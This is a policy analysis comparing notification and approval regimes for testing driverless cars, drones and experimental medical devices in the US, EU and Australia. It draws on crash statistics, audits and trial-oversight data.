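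If nobody died over those miles, they would show only that the fleet was probably no worse than human drivers. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the fleet would need about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need about 11 billion miles to show reliably that its cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers.

A regulator cannot require a start-up to drive 275 million miles before it begins testing, so an approval regime cannot depend on proof that a system causes fewer deaths than a human driver. Officials have to judge from other evidence, such as the design, the operators' training and how the software behaves in near misses. Because so many miles are needed, a company that files a notice and then drives a few million miles without a fatal crash has shown very little about its fatality rate.

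### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo is the only driverless company whose mileage comes close to the threshold. It reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The human rate that Kalra and Paddock used would predict about three deaths over that distance. Waymo's record is not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Counting that crash against Waymo seems unfair, but excluding it means somebody has to assign blame in every crash, including those in the human baseline.

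Waymo avoids this by counting every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault, and comparing the total with what human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas. It publishes the reduction both as a percentage and as a number of crashes, so readers can work out the approximate totals.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
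|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 435 | About 78 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,030 | About 185 | 82% |

The first row rests on only three crashes, but the difference is too large to be luck. If only chance affected Waymo's count, three crashes would be consistent with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, which is at least 85% below the human figure. Serious injuries are also frequent enough for smaller companies to learn from. On these numbers, human drivers have one such crash about every 4.7 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it matches them.

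The latest peer-reviewed analysis by Waymo's researchers (Kusano and colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. There were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The team's earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes but 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The gap suggests that Waymo's advantage is smaller in minor collisions, many of which probably involve somebody else hitting a Waymo.

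Other research uses insurance claims. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims from human drivers in the same postal areas and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries, as summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The reductions were 86% and 90% against newer cars with modern driver assistance, so Waymo's advantage is not solely the result of comparing its new cars with older ones. Third-party claims also track legal responsibility more closely than a count of all crashes does.

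Waymo employees worked on all these studies, and the company benefits from the results. The best check so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. It analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles but higher in Austin. The Austin figure probably rests on few miles, because driverless service there was only starting in 2024, but it could also reflect a real safety problem in a new city.

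Quartz (2026) reports two limits that analysts have pointed out: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The first is less of a problem for the comparison, which uses human crashes from the same areas, than for applying the result elsewhere. A good record on Phoenix's surface streets doesn't show that the cars are safe on motorways.

The figures have other limitations. A robotaxi often travels empty, so it has fewer people aboard to injure than a car with a human driver, which lowers its injury rate however well it drives. The 82% fall in airbag crashes suggests that this is not the main explanation, since airbags that deploy in an occupied car the robotaxi hits would still count. The 270 million miles also span several years of software updates, so the average is weaker evidence about the version on the road today. Even so, the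 insurance claims, the independent study and Waymo's own counts use different measures and all show large reductions, so the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers on the streets where they run is well supported.

None of this applies to other companies. Waymo combines the crash reports it must file with mileage it chooses to publish (Waymo, 2025). Tesla, Zoox and Avride file crash reports under the same order, but the order does not require them to publish the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. A company with a poor rate has a reason to withhold its mileage, so the published comparisons may make the industry look safer than it is.

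### What the states' filings contributed

The crash data in these comparisons come from the federal order, the mileage from Waymo, and the human benchmarks from police and insurance records. Arizona's filings include neither crashes nor mileage. In 2026 the Texas authorisation added the size of each company's fleet, which is useful but a crude measure of exposure, since one car may drive all day while another stays parked. Austin's voluntary dashboard shows some events that the federal order misses, such as stalled cars, but it also lacks mileage.

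California, which has an approval regime, has the best state data. Its permit holders must report their miles, so officials can check the mileage used to calculate Waymo's crash rate as well as the crashes. Under the 2026 rules, officials also receive reports of hard braking and stoppages in live lanes, which occur often enough to reveal a problem after thousands of miles instead of hundreds of millions. California made this reporting a condition of its permits, but a notification regime could also require it.

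Waymo drove 92 million of its miles in Phoenix, where it needed no approval, and the independent study found that it had fewer crashes than human drivers there, as well as in the two Californian cities. Defenders of light rules can fairly cite this as good evidence that a careful company can test safely without a permit. But it is weak evidence about Arizona's rules, because they also applied to Uber, and the state collected no figures that would have helped it tell the two companies apart.

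## Drones: from notifying airports to waivers and permits

From 2012 to 2018, an American hobbyist could fly a drone next to an airport after telling the airport, which had no power to refuse. This was close to a pure notification regime. Commercial operators have always faced stricter rules. They still need case-by-case permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning farther than the operator can see with the naked eye.

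### A message to the airport

The notice rule was part of section 336 of a 2012 aviation law. The Senate's version would have exempted most model aircraft from drone regulation. According to the law firm Thompson Coburn's summary, *FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012* (2024), the committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills added the duty to notify. Anyone flying a model aircraft within five miles of an airport had to give prior notice to the airport's operator and to its control tower, if it had one. The section also barred the FAA from making new rules for hobby aircraft that met the section's conditions, such as giving way to manned aircraft.

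Congress did not say how hobbyists should give notice or what the notice should contain. The aviation lawyer Russell Klingaman pointed out that a note taped to the airport fence would be enough, or a message from "Joe" saying that he would be flying nearby a lot that year (Klingaman, in *Ideas for Airports Dealing with Nearby Model Drone/UAS Operations*). The FAA suggested questions for airport staff to ask, such as where, when and how high the hobbyist planned to fly, but the law did not require anyone to answer them.

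An airport could object to a flight on safety grounds but could not prohibit it. The FAA expected hobbyists to respect an objection and said it would regard flying despite one as endangering the airspace. To stop a flight, the airport had to call the control tower, the police or the FAA and persuade them to act.

Klingaman worried that these notices could expose airports to lawsuits. A small airfield's manager who received a notice then knew about a possible hazard anywhere within five miles, an area of almost 80 square miles. If a drone hit an aeroplane, someone might sue the airport for handling the notice badly. Klingaman suggested that airports publish a standing objection to every drone flight within five miles. That might protect an airport in court, but it would not help hobbyists tell which flights are dangerous.

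Before 2016, commercial operators needed an individual exemption to fly at all, and a typical exemption banned flights within five nautical miles of an airport without a letter of agreement from its management or separate FAA permission. A pilot photographing a house near an airport for an estate agent therefore needed one of these, while a hobbyist photographing the same house only had to notify the airport.

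### Notices that nobody collected

Section 336 did not require airports to keep the notices or pass them on to the FAA. Giving notice was also a nuisance. Ben Marcus, who ran the drone software company AirMap, described one flight that led to several calls between him, the airport's managers, its control tower and the local FAA office (AOPA's *Drone notification made easy*). The closest thing to a register of notices was a private online dashboard, built by AirMap, that showed airports the planned flights nearby. By April 2016 more than 50 airports were using it, but the airport executives' association that helped develop it had members at more than 850.

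The DOT Office of Inspector General (2016), which audits the US Department of Transportation, found that FAA field offices did not know where or when most drones would be flying in their areas. Reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots, had risen to over 100 a month. The total since 2014 later passed 6,000, according to AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans*, which summarised a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The FAA accepted that the figures were weak, because radar often misses small drones and pilots find it hard to be sure what they have seen.

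A register of notices would have made the sightings much more useful. When a pilot reported a drone near a runway, an official could have checked whether anybody had given notice of a flight there. If most of the reported drones had no notice on file, the FAA needed to enforce the rule. If hobbyists had given notice of most of them, notice was not keeping the airspace safe and the FAA needed the power to refuse flights. From the sightings alone, the FAA could not tell which explanation was right or how many drones flew without causing trouble. The Flight Safety Foundation described one study, around the airport at Daytona Beach in Florida, that sampled drone flights directly because so few researchers had tried to.

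Two events in 2017 exposed other weaknesses. In May a federal appeals court struck down the FAA's requirement that hobbyists register their drones, because section 336 barred such rules. Congress restored registration that December. In September a hobby drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island, New York. The helicopter landed safely. The drone's operator had flown it about two and a half miles away, out of his sight. He did not know about the temporary flight restrictions in the area, and a notice rule does little about people who don't know the rules.

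Congress repealed section 336 in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. Rupprecht Law notes that some of the Act's drone provisions were almost copies of the 2012 law. However, hobbyists now needed prior authorisation to fly in controlled airspace, the zones around busier airports where air traffic controllers manage flights. They also had to register and pass a basic knowledge test. The Act dropped the duty to notify outside controlled airspace, so someone flying beside a small airfield with no tower generally no longer has to tell anyone.

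### Approval in seconds

When FAA staff handled each request to fly a drone in controlled airspace, approval could take weeks. In 2017 the FAA began testing the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), and hobbyists gained access to it in 2019. FAA staff divide the airspace around an airport into squares about a mile across and set a maximum height for drones in each, from zero to 400 feet. To request permission, a pilot enters a place, time and height into a phone app from an approved company. The software checks the request against the limit for that square and any temporary restrictions, and usually replies within seconds.

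If the limit in a square is 200 feet, a request to fly at 150 feet gets automatic approval. A commercial pilot who wants to fly at 300 feet can request a human review, which takes longer.

This is legally an approval, but the pilot waits no longer than the old phone call took. It works much like a general permit in Biber and Ruhl's sense, because the FAA studies each square only once. It also gives the FAA a central record of who planned to fly where and when, which the agency never got from six years of notices. The DOT Office of Inspector General counted this process among the first working parts of a traffic management system for drones.

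Authorisation can be this fast because the main danger from a small drone near an airport is that it will be in the wrong place at the wrong height, and officials can map safe heights in advance. The software does not assess whether the drone is reliable or the pilot competent, and it does not affect pilots who never open the app. Since the change, the FAA has still received more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but the number of drones has also grown, so the reports can't show whether authorisation works better than notice did.

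### Waivers for flights out of sight

The FAA's main rule for commercial drones, known as Part 107, dates from June 2016. A pilot who has passed a written test can fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds at up to 400 feet if it stays in sight and gives way to all other aircraft. The FAA does not certify the drone, and a pilot outside controlled airspace does not have to give notice or get approval for each flight. An operator who wants to depart from certain parts of the rule, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight, must apply for a waiver, which the FAA can grant if it finds that the operation would be safe.

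A BVLOS applicant has to explain how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). Most successful applicants planned to use ADS-B receivers, which pick up the positions that other aircraft broadcast. Gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to broadcast, so the receivers can miss them. Representatives of private pilots told GAO that drones should carry ADS-B and a second means of detection, such as cameras or microphones. But the weight of extra equipment can make a drone less safe.

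The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) found that the FAA had disapproved 73% of early requests for operational waivers and explained its refusals poorly. The approval rate later fell further. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, put it at about 9% in 2023 and 19% in 2024, when the FAA approved 809 waivers of all kinds, 203 of them for BVLOS flights (Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*). Those figures imply about 4,300 applications in 2024, up from about 2,500 in 2023.

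The FAA may have refused four in five applications because the plans were dangerous, or because applicants had to guess what it wanted. There is good evidence for the second explanation. More than half of 15 industry representatives told GAO that the FAA had not clearly communicated its requirements, and some had received conflicting answers from different offices. The FAA has since published a video and a list of guiding questions, but by March 2026 it had still not explained how its offices divide up a review, according to GAO. A high refusal rate shows that a regime is strict, but not that it picks out the unsafe applicants. Pennsylvania and the self-driving companies probably learned more from the state's requests for more documents than they would have from unexplained refusals.

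Since April 2025, police and fire departments have been able to request a combined waiver by email, using prepared checklists instead of the individual safety cases that used to take months, according to DroneXL (2026). One version covers flights at or below 200 feet, or close above rooftops and other obstructions, where few manned aircraft fly. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers, and the checklists probably account for much of the increase. The FAA has also started using AI to process Part 107 waivers with less labour, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

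Accounts of the inspector general's June 2025 audit give a much larger number. McNabb (2025), in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, reports that BVLOS approvals rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. The same audit counted only 190 BVLOS waivers, held by 134 operators, as of October 2024. Exemptions and air carrier certificates also count as approvals, but the FAA had issued only six of those certificates to drone companies. The larger figure probably counts individual flights or operations that the FAA had allowed, not applications that officials reviewed. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports a forecast of more than a million by 2027, which is much more plausible as a count of flights or operations than of separate licences.

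### What the FAA learned from the flights

The FAA runs partnership programmes in which operators fly BVLOS and share their data. One of them, BEYOND, began in 2020 and had logged 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them BVLOS, when its first phase ended in 2024. Nearly all the flights had a visual observer, a person on the ground who watches the sky for other aircraft, much as a safety driver watches the road. Of the more than 44,000 BVLOS flights that the auditors examined, fewer than 763 had no observer. Flights without observers matter most for parcel delivery, because a company that has to post people along every route saves little by using drones. Even 763 such flights without a collision would, by the 3/n rule, be compatible with a collision rate as high as about one in 250 flights.

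The FAA's records were unreliable. Its data showed one operator flying with observers, but the operator told the auditors that it flew without them, so the figure of 763 may also be wrong. FAA staff entered some data by hand, placed several operators in the wrong programme and kept results in separate offices. Two participants accounted for 95% of the BVLOS flights in BEYOND. The FAA had also stopped collecting data on economic benefits and on how communities felt about the flights, although both were stated aims of the programme.

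The U.S. Department of Transportation says that BEYOND produced critical safety data that informed the new BVLOS rule, but the auditors found that the data had limited use for rulemaking. Both could be partly true, since officials who work with operators for four years learn things that the data doesn't record. Even when a partnership programme requires reports, they can fail to answer basic questions, such as how often a drone without an observer comes too close to a helicopter, if nobody designs them to do so. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to put all BVLOS flight data into a single searchable system, and planned to carry them out by the end of May 2026.

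Accident reports under Part 107 give the FAA little additional information. An operator must report to the FAA within ten days if a drone seriously injures someone, knocks anyone unconscious, or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. Operators don't have to report a drone that loses power over a suburb and falls into a hedge, or one that narrowly misses a helicopter. They also don't have to report flight hours, just as NHTSA's crash-reporting order for cars doesn't require companies to report miles driven.

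### Delivery drones that crashed

Companies that deliver parcels by drone for payment normally need an air carrier certificate, a version of the approval that airlines hold. Getting one used to take two and a half years on average and now takes six to eight months, according to McNabb. Only seven drone operators hold one. They have been through far more review than any company testing cars in Texas, but some of their drones have crashed.

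Amazon has had the best-known accidents. In June 2021 one of its drones fell at a test site in Oregon and started a brush fire that burned about 25 acres. In December 2024 two of its newer MK30 drones crashed there within minutes of each other in light rain. A software update had made their height sensors more sensitive to rain, which disturbed the sensors, so the software treated the drones as having landed and cut the motors in mid-air. The FAA had cleared the MK30 for BVLOS deliveries weeks before the crashes. Amazon stopped deliveries in Texas and Arizona in January 2025 and resumed about two months later, after the FAA approved its changes.

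In October 2025 two more MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, a few minutes apart. Amazon paused its flights there and resumed within days, with extra checks for tall obstacles, while the FAA and the NTSB investigated. A reviewer who approved the delivery area months earlier could hardly have known about a temporary crane. But the second crash was avoidable in principle, because the first had already shown that something was in the way. A rule grounding nearby drones after any unexplained crash would address this, and it could work under a notification regime too.

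Amazon chose to pause after both pairs of crashes, as Uber did the day after the Tempe crash. If Amazon had not paused, the FAA could have acted, since it can suspend a carrier's certificate immediately in an emergency. Texas cannot do this to a robotaxi company whose cars drive dangerously. The earlier review also seems to have helped, since the FAA already knew the drone and could judge whether Amazon's changes were adequate. But pausing is a small loss for Amazon, and a start-up with one product and little cash would find the decision harder.

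### Part 108

The waivers were supposed to be temporary, and the industry has waited since 2016 for a general rule on BVLOS flights. Congress ordered the FAA to propose one by September 2024, but the FAA did not publish its proposal, known as Part 108, until 7 August 2025. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the proposal covers parcel delivery, agriculture, surveying, public safety, recreation and flight testing. Flights would have to stay at or below 400 feet and operate from fixed sites with controlled access.

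Smaller operations would need a permit, and larger or riskier ones a certificate, which involves closer scrutiny of how the company manages safety. A parcel company with a permit could have up to 100 drones in use, a cap low enough to restrain a new entrant, unlike Nevada's robotaxi caps. Every operator would also need the FAA to approve the area where it intends to fly, so Part 108 would still require approval, but under published conditions instead of individual negotiation.

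The drones would go through a lighter process than traditional certification. A manufacturer would obtain an "airworthiness acceptance" by showing compliance with industry standards that the FAA has approved, as FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains. Much would depend on the standards, because approval would rest mostly on the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance. A standard that required manufacturers to test height sensors in rain, and to repeat the test after each software update, might have caught the fault in Amazon's drones.

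The proposal also contains reporting and record-keeping duties. These will be much more useful if they cover flight hours and near misses as well as accidents, and if the FAA collects the data in one place, which it did not manage to do in its partnership programmes.

The most disputed provision would change who gives way. Today a small drone must yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, a manned aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a Part 108 drone in some circumstances, with exceptions such as near airports and over the most densely populated areas (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Drone companies find it hard to detect a glider that isn't broadcasting, but a glider pilot who struggles to see a small drone would have the duty to avoid it. The provision moves part of the risk of a new technology from the companies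 that profit from it to people who never agreed to take part, and the case for it depends on how cheaply those pilots could fit a broadcasting device. The FAA reopened comments on the subject in January 2026.

The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 without making the text public. In *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, written for a trade association of helicopter operators, Harrison (2026) asks whether the rule will preserve an equivalent level of safety for everyone already in the airspace. The FAA had still not published the rule on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, so BVLOS operators still depend on waivers and exemptions.

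Thierer would recognise the harm in this delay. Ten years of case-by-case waivers favoured companies with the resources to apply repeatedly, and kept observers on flights that may not have needed them. But the FAA could have written a narrower general rule years ago for low flights close to buildings, which is roughly what it gave police and fire departments in 2025. The delay came at least partly from putting flights with very different risks through the same process.

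### Europe's declarations

Since January 2024, the EU has allowed some BVLOS flights on the basis of a declaration instead of an authorisation. Low-risk flights within sight of the pilot need no approval of the individual operation. For two standard scenarios, the operator declares to the national aviation authority that it meets the published conditions, and may begin once the authority has checked that the declaration is complete and confirmed receipt. Other medium-risk flights need an authorisation based on a risk assessment, so a company that wanted to deliver parcels across a suburb would have to apply.

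The BVLOS scenario covers only flights over sparsely populated areas, no higher than 120 metres, in a zone that the operator keeps clear of bystanders. The drone must stay within one kilometre of the pilot, or two if observers are watching the airspace. It also needs a class label showing that it meets technical requirements.

A European authority has almost as little discretion over a drone operator's declaration as the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles has over a robotaxi company's form. The difference is that European regulators had already studied this kind of flight, fixed the distances and required the operator to keep strangers out of the area, so that a false or careless declaration would endanger few people.

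## Medical device trials that start without the regulator's approval

In the United States and Australia, companies can start many trials of experimental medical devices without the regulator's approval, but an ethics board must review and approve the plan. A US board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution that runs it. Arizona and Texas do not require anyone outside the company to agree to a test of a self-driving car with a safety driver.

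### Two routes through US law

The US rules, in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), part 812 of the online federal code, classify trials by how seriously the device could harm participants. A "significant risk" device could cause a participant serious harm. The definition names implants, life-sustaining devices, devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, and any other device that is as dangerous.

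Before testing such a device, the company, known as the sponsor, must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices. It sends the trial plan, an analysis of the risks, the consent forms and a report of all earlier tests, including unpublished and unfavourable ones. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the FDA objects.

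This is tacit approval, and the FDA can later withdraw it if, for example, it has reason to believe the risks outweigh the benefits, or if the sponsor left out material information. The sponsor can normally have a hearing first, but the FDA can stop a trial immediately if continuing it would pose an unreasonable risk to public health.

For a "non-significant risk" device, the rules treat the trial as if the FDA had already approved it, so the sponsor sends the agency nothing. The sponsor briefly explains to the ethics board why the device does not pose a significant risk, gets the board's approval, labels the device as experimental, monitors the trial and makes sure that participants give informed consent. The FDA therefore can't tell from its files how many of these trials are under way.

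Some trials are exempt from nearly all of part 812. They include tests of non-invasive diagnostic devices whose results doctors confirm by an established method. They also include tests of devices that already have 510(k) clearance, if the sponsor tests them for their cleared use. The FDA grants this clearance when it finds that a device is substantially equivalent to one on the market.

### One piece of software, three trials

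Suppose a company has written software that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is melanoma, a skin cancer that can be fatal if treated late. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three trials of the software.

| What happens to patients | Probable class | What the FDA receives before the start | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist examines everyone as usual, and nobody acts on the software's score | Exempt | Nothing | Ethics board |
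| The score decides who sees the dermatologist first, and everyone has an appointment within two weeks | Non-significant risk | Nothing | Ethics board, on both the class and the trial |
| Patients with a low score go home without an examination | Significant risk | Full application | Ethics board, and the FDA by approval or 30 days' silence |

All three trials use the same code, but the class depends on what happens to a patient when the software is wrong. In the trial where the dermatologist examines everyone as usual, a melanoma missed by the software does the patient no harm. If patients with low scores are sent home without that examination, one of them may have an undiagnosed cancer.

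The company first judges whether its device poses a significant risk, and it has an incentive to say it doesn't, because a significant-risk application means a lot of paperwork and up to a month's wait. The ethics board then accepts or rejects that judgement. If the board decides that the risk is significant, the company must tell the FDA within five working days and cannot start the trial until it has applied and either received approval or waited 30 days. The FDA can also demand an application if it knows about the trial.

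If the board wrongly agrees with the company, nobody has to tell the FDA. The agency might learn of the mistake from an inspection, or when the company submits the results in order to sell the device. An injury might also reveal it, because even in a non-significant-risk trial the sponsor must report unexpected serious harm to the FDA within ten working days.

That duty would work badly for the mole software. A patient wrongly told that a mole was harmless might be diagnosed a year later by a doctor who had never heard of the trial. The duty also covers only harm that differs in nature, severity or frequency from what the company's plan described, and the plan would have listed missed cancers as a known risk. The company would therefore have to notice that the software was missing more cancers than predicted, which it could do only by following up the patients who had been told their moles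 were harmless.

A sponsor that decides an unexpected harm poses an unreasonable risk to participants must end the affected part of the trial within five working days of that decision, and within 15 working days of first hearing about the harm. It can't restart without approval from both the ethics board and the FDA, even if the device is in the lower-risk class and the trial began without FDA approval.

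### How well ethics boards catch risk

In the best-known test of US ethics boards, reported in GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), undercover investigators set up fictitious companies, forged documents and invented a medical device. They modelled it on a surgical product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market for harming patients, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. They sent a trial plan, signed by a made-up doctor, to three boards. Two rejected it, and the third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it unanimously.

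Coast complained that the investigators had deceived it with a false clearance number and a forged medical licence, BioWorld reported. The complaint about the licence is fair, since Coast had asked for proof of it and received a forgery. The complaint about the clearance number is weaker, because the FDA publishes its clearances and a board member could have checked. Coast closed after the affair, once it had transferred its trials to other boards, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

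One fake application to three boards can't establish an error rate. But two rejections out of three are less reassuring than they sound, because the sponsor chooses the board. If each board independently had a two-thirds chance of rejecting a dangerous trial, all three would reject it about 30% of the time, so a sponsor willing to try all three would get approval about 70% of the time. Under part 812, the sponsor of a supposedly low-risk trial must tell the FDA if a board puts the device in the higher-risk class, but not if a board refuses the trial for some other reason.

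The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), Australia's regulator, wrote in its *Consultation on proposed regulatory changes for clinical trials of medical devices* (2022) that some of the country's ethics committees had solid expertise in devices but a number of others did not, because their members came from pharmacology, specialist medicine and ethics. Sometimes a committee without that expertise had to find an outside adviser, or the sponsor had to find another committee. Australia has more than 200 ethics committees, and TGA inspectors check the hospitals and clinics that run trials but not the committees.

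### Australia's notice and its little-used alternative

Under Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a sponsor that has ethics approval and permission from the institution hosting the trial may start after filing an online form with the regulator, the TGA, and paying a fee. According to the TGA's *Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme*, the regulator evaluates no data about the trial at that point.

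Under the Clinical Trial Approval scheme, TGA staff examine the scientific evidence about the product and decide whether the trial may go ahead. In 2022 this review cost A$19,699 and took an estimated three months. Approval is compulsory only for the highest-risk class of biologicals (treatments made from living cells or tissues). Even there, TGA's *Review of the Clinical Trial Approval (CTA) Scheme* lists exceptions, such as when a comparable foreign regulator has approved an equivalent trial. For everything else, the sponsor can choose notification after discussing it with the ethics committee.

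Sponsors of device trials in Australia almost always notify the regulator rather than seek its approval. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) received 1,260 notices of new trials in the year to June 2025, according to its *Performance Report 2024-25* (2026). Of these, 228 were for devices alone, and another 576 combined a device with a medicine or a biological. Policinska and Cecchele (2026), in *Clinical Trials and Good Clinical Practice*, counted two trials approved under the approval scheme in the previous year. In the five years before the 2022 consultation, every device trial in Australia used notification, including any that put a new kind of implant into people.

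Pennsylvania's voluntary permits probably appealed to self-driving companies as a stamp of approval. An Australian sponsor already has one from its ethics committee, so it would gain little from paying for the regulator's approval as well and waiting three months.

In 2022 the TGA proposed requiring approval before certain implants and invasive devices were used in people for the first time. It expected this to affect at most 20 trials a year. Its main argument was that doctors can usually just stop giving a harmful medicine, whereas removing a faulty implant from the heart or brain takes a dangerous operation. For implants, a power to stop the trial therefore protects future participants much better than it protects people who already have the device.

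Most of the 66 responses backed closer oversight, according to the TGA's *Proposed regulatory changes for clinical trials of medical devices* (2023), but those from device companies and the firms that run trials for them mostly did not. These companies feared delay, higher costs and lost investment, doubted that the TGA had the expertise to assess some devices, and saw no evidence of a problem with the existing system. The last argument is weakened by the fact that the TGA did not inspect device trials at the time, so it was poorly placed to find a problem.

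Under a compromise the minister approved in June 2023, sponsors could still notify Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) of a trial instead of seeking its approval. Since 2024, the notification form has asked whether the device is new to humans and whether a trial elsewhere stopped for safety reasons. If the notice describes a first human trial of a high-risk device such as a heart valve, pacemaker or brain stimulator, TGA clinicians and engineers may review the safety data, but the trial can start during the review. The TGA's March 2024 guidance on these reviews lists the possible responses to a serious problem: asking for a pause, talking to the ethics committee, inspecting the site or proposing to stop the trial.

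This is much better than filing the notice unread. But a surgeon may implant the device in the first patient before the reviewers reach a conclusion, which is the harm that prompted the reform. A 30-day wait on the US model for those 20 or fewer trials a year would have prevented most of that harm, with a fraction of the delay the industry feared. Policinska and Cecchele's July 2026 slides include no figure for trials paused or stopped after such a review.

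Outsiders can learn even less about halted trials in the United States. The FDA will not disclose that an application exists until it approves the device for sale, unless the application is already public knowledge.

### What the inspectors found

TGA inspectors began routine visits to medicine trials in August 2022 and added device trials in November 2023. In 2025 they carried out 21 inspections covering 31 trials, all of which had started by notification. That is about one trial inspected for every 40 that start in a year. The inspectors announced every visit in advance.

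TGA's *Good Clinical Practice (GCP) Inspection Program 2025* (2026) reports that only three of 21 inspections found nothing wrong. No inspection found a "critical" fault, the worst grade, and every site had fixed its problems by the time the report came out. The most common fault was poor records. In 14 inspections, the site had departed in some way from its protocol, the written plan that the ethics committee approved. In one serious case, a participant who did not meet the entry criteria received the treatment anyway. Inspectors found no case of missing consent, but some consent forms were deficient, and the worst did not tell participants what compensation they could get if the trial injured them.

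The TGA calls this a high level of compliance. That seems fair for the sites it visited, but it chooses sites by risk, so they are not a random sample. The inspectors could find these faults only because each trial had an approved protocol to compare with what the staff had done. Arizona's officials had no such protocol to check Uber's tests against.

Policinska and Cecchele list common errors in the notices, including forms that name no experimental product and forms with a start date earlier than the submission date. The second error may be a typing mistake, or the trial may have begun before the regulator heard of it.

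### Speed and the choice of country

Being able to start trials quickly is a selling point for Australia. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of Cancer Trials Australia, a network that helps hospitals run cancer trials, ranks the country third in the world for the number of Phase 1 trials, the small early tests of a new treatment in people. Notices for Phase 1 trials rose by 28% in the year to June 2025, from 378 to 485.

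Notification probably contributes to this, but the figures don't isolate its effect, because Australia also refunds part of small companies' research spending through the tax system and has good hospitals. The evidence is weaker still for devices, since device-only notices rose by 3% in the same year. In the United Kingdom, the regulator, MHRA, reviews device trials before they start. It reported 17% more clinical investigations in 2025 and attributed the rise to AI-enabled devices and neurotechnology. The periods differ and a single year is weak evidence, but prior review evidently did not stop device companies from running trials there.

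It is much clearer that sponsors already in Australia avoid the slower route when they can. This supports the industry's claim that three months matter to a company, but it doesn't show that 20 trials a year would have gone abroad.

### What a road test lacks

In a notified device trial, somebody independent has read the plan, and participants know that the device is experimental, have heard about the risks and can leave the trial. Uber's tests did not give anyone in Tempe these protections.

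The company must also follow the plan after the trial starts. In a US significant-risk trial, the sponsor needs prior approval for any change that could affect participants' safety. It can make smaller design changes without prior approval if it tells the FDA within five working days. Under such a rule, Uber would have needed approval to go from two operators per car to one. California considered a similar requirement to update safety cases but dropped it.

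Device trials also record how much the device is used. US investigators must record the date and time of each use on each participant, so the sponsor can calculate how often the device does harm. The federal crash files alone don't contain enough information for that calculation. Small trials still can't rule out rare harms. If none of 100 participants is seriously injured, the result is still compatible with an injury rate as high as 3%, by the 3/n rule.

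Sponsors of clinical trials in Australia must report more than injuries. *TGA Clinical Trial Initiatives* (Policinska, 2025) lists significant safety issues, urgent safety measures, and unexpected serious reactions to medicines and to devices. Under a similar rule for autonomous vehicles, a company that changed its software after a near miss would have to report the change as an urgent safety measure.

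Public registration is the weakest of these protections for devices. Australia's national ethics statement requires researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone. US law requires registration of many device trials, but if the device has never been on the market, the entry can stay hidden from the public until the FDA lets the company sell the device.

### People who cannot consent

Some devices are for patients who can't consent, such as people in cardiac arrest. US rules allow trials on these patients under strict conditions, but the FDA's silence then no longer counts as approval. The sponsor must file a separate application and may not start without written authorisation, which the FDA must grant or refuse within 30 days. The sponsor must also tell the community about the trial beforehand, and copies of what it disclosed go into a public file.

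When patients cannot consent to a device trial, US law requires an explicit decision from the regulator and more publicity. Pedestrians near a test car have not consented either, but Arizona and Texas require neither a decision nor publicity. A defender of those states could argue that an unconscious patient receives the experimental treatment itself, whereas a pedestrian faces a small added risk on an already dangerous road. That is a good reason to require less than a full medical review, but it doesn't explain why residents should be told nothing.

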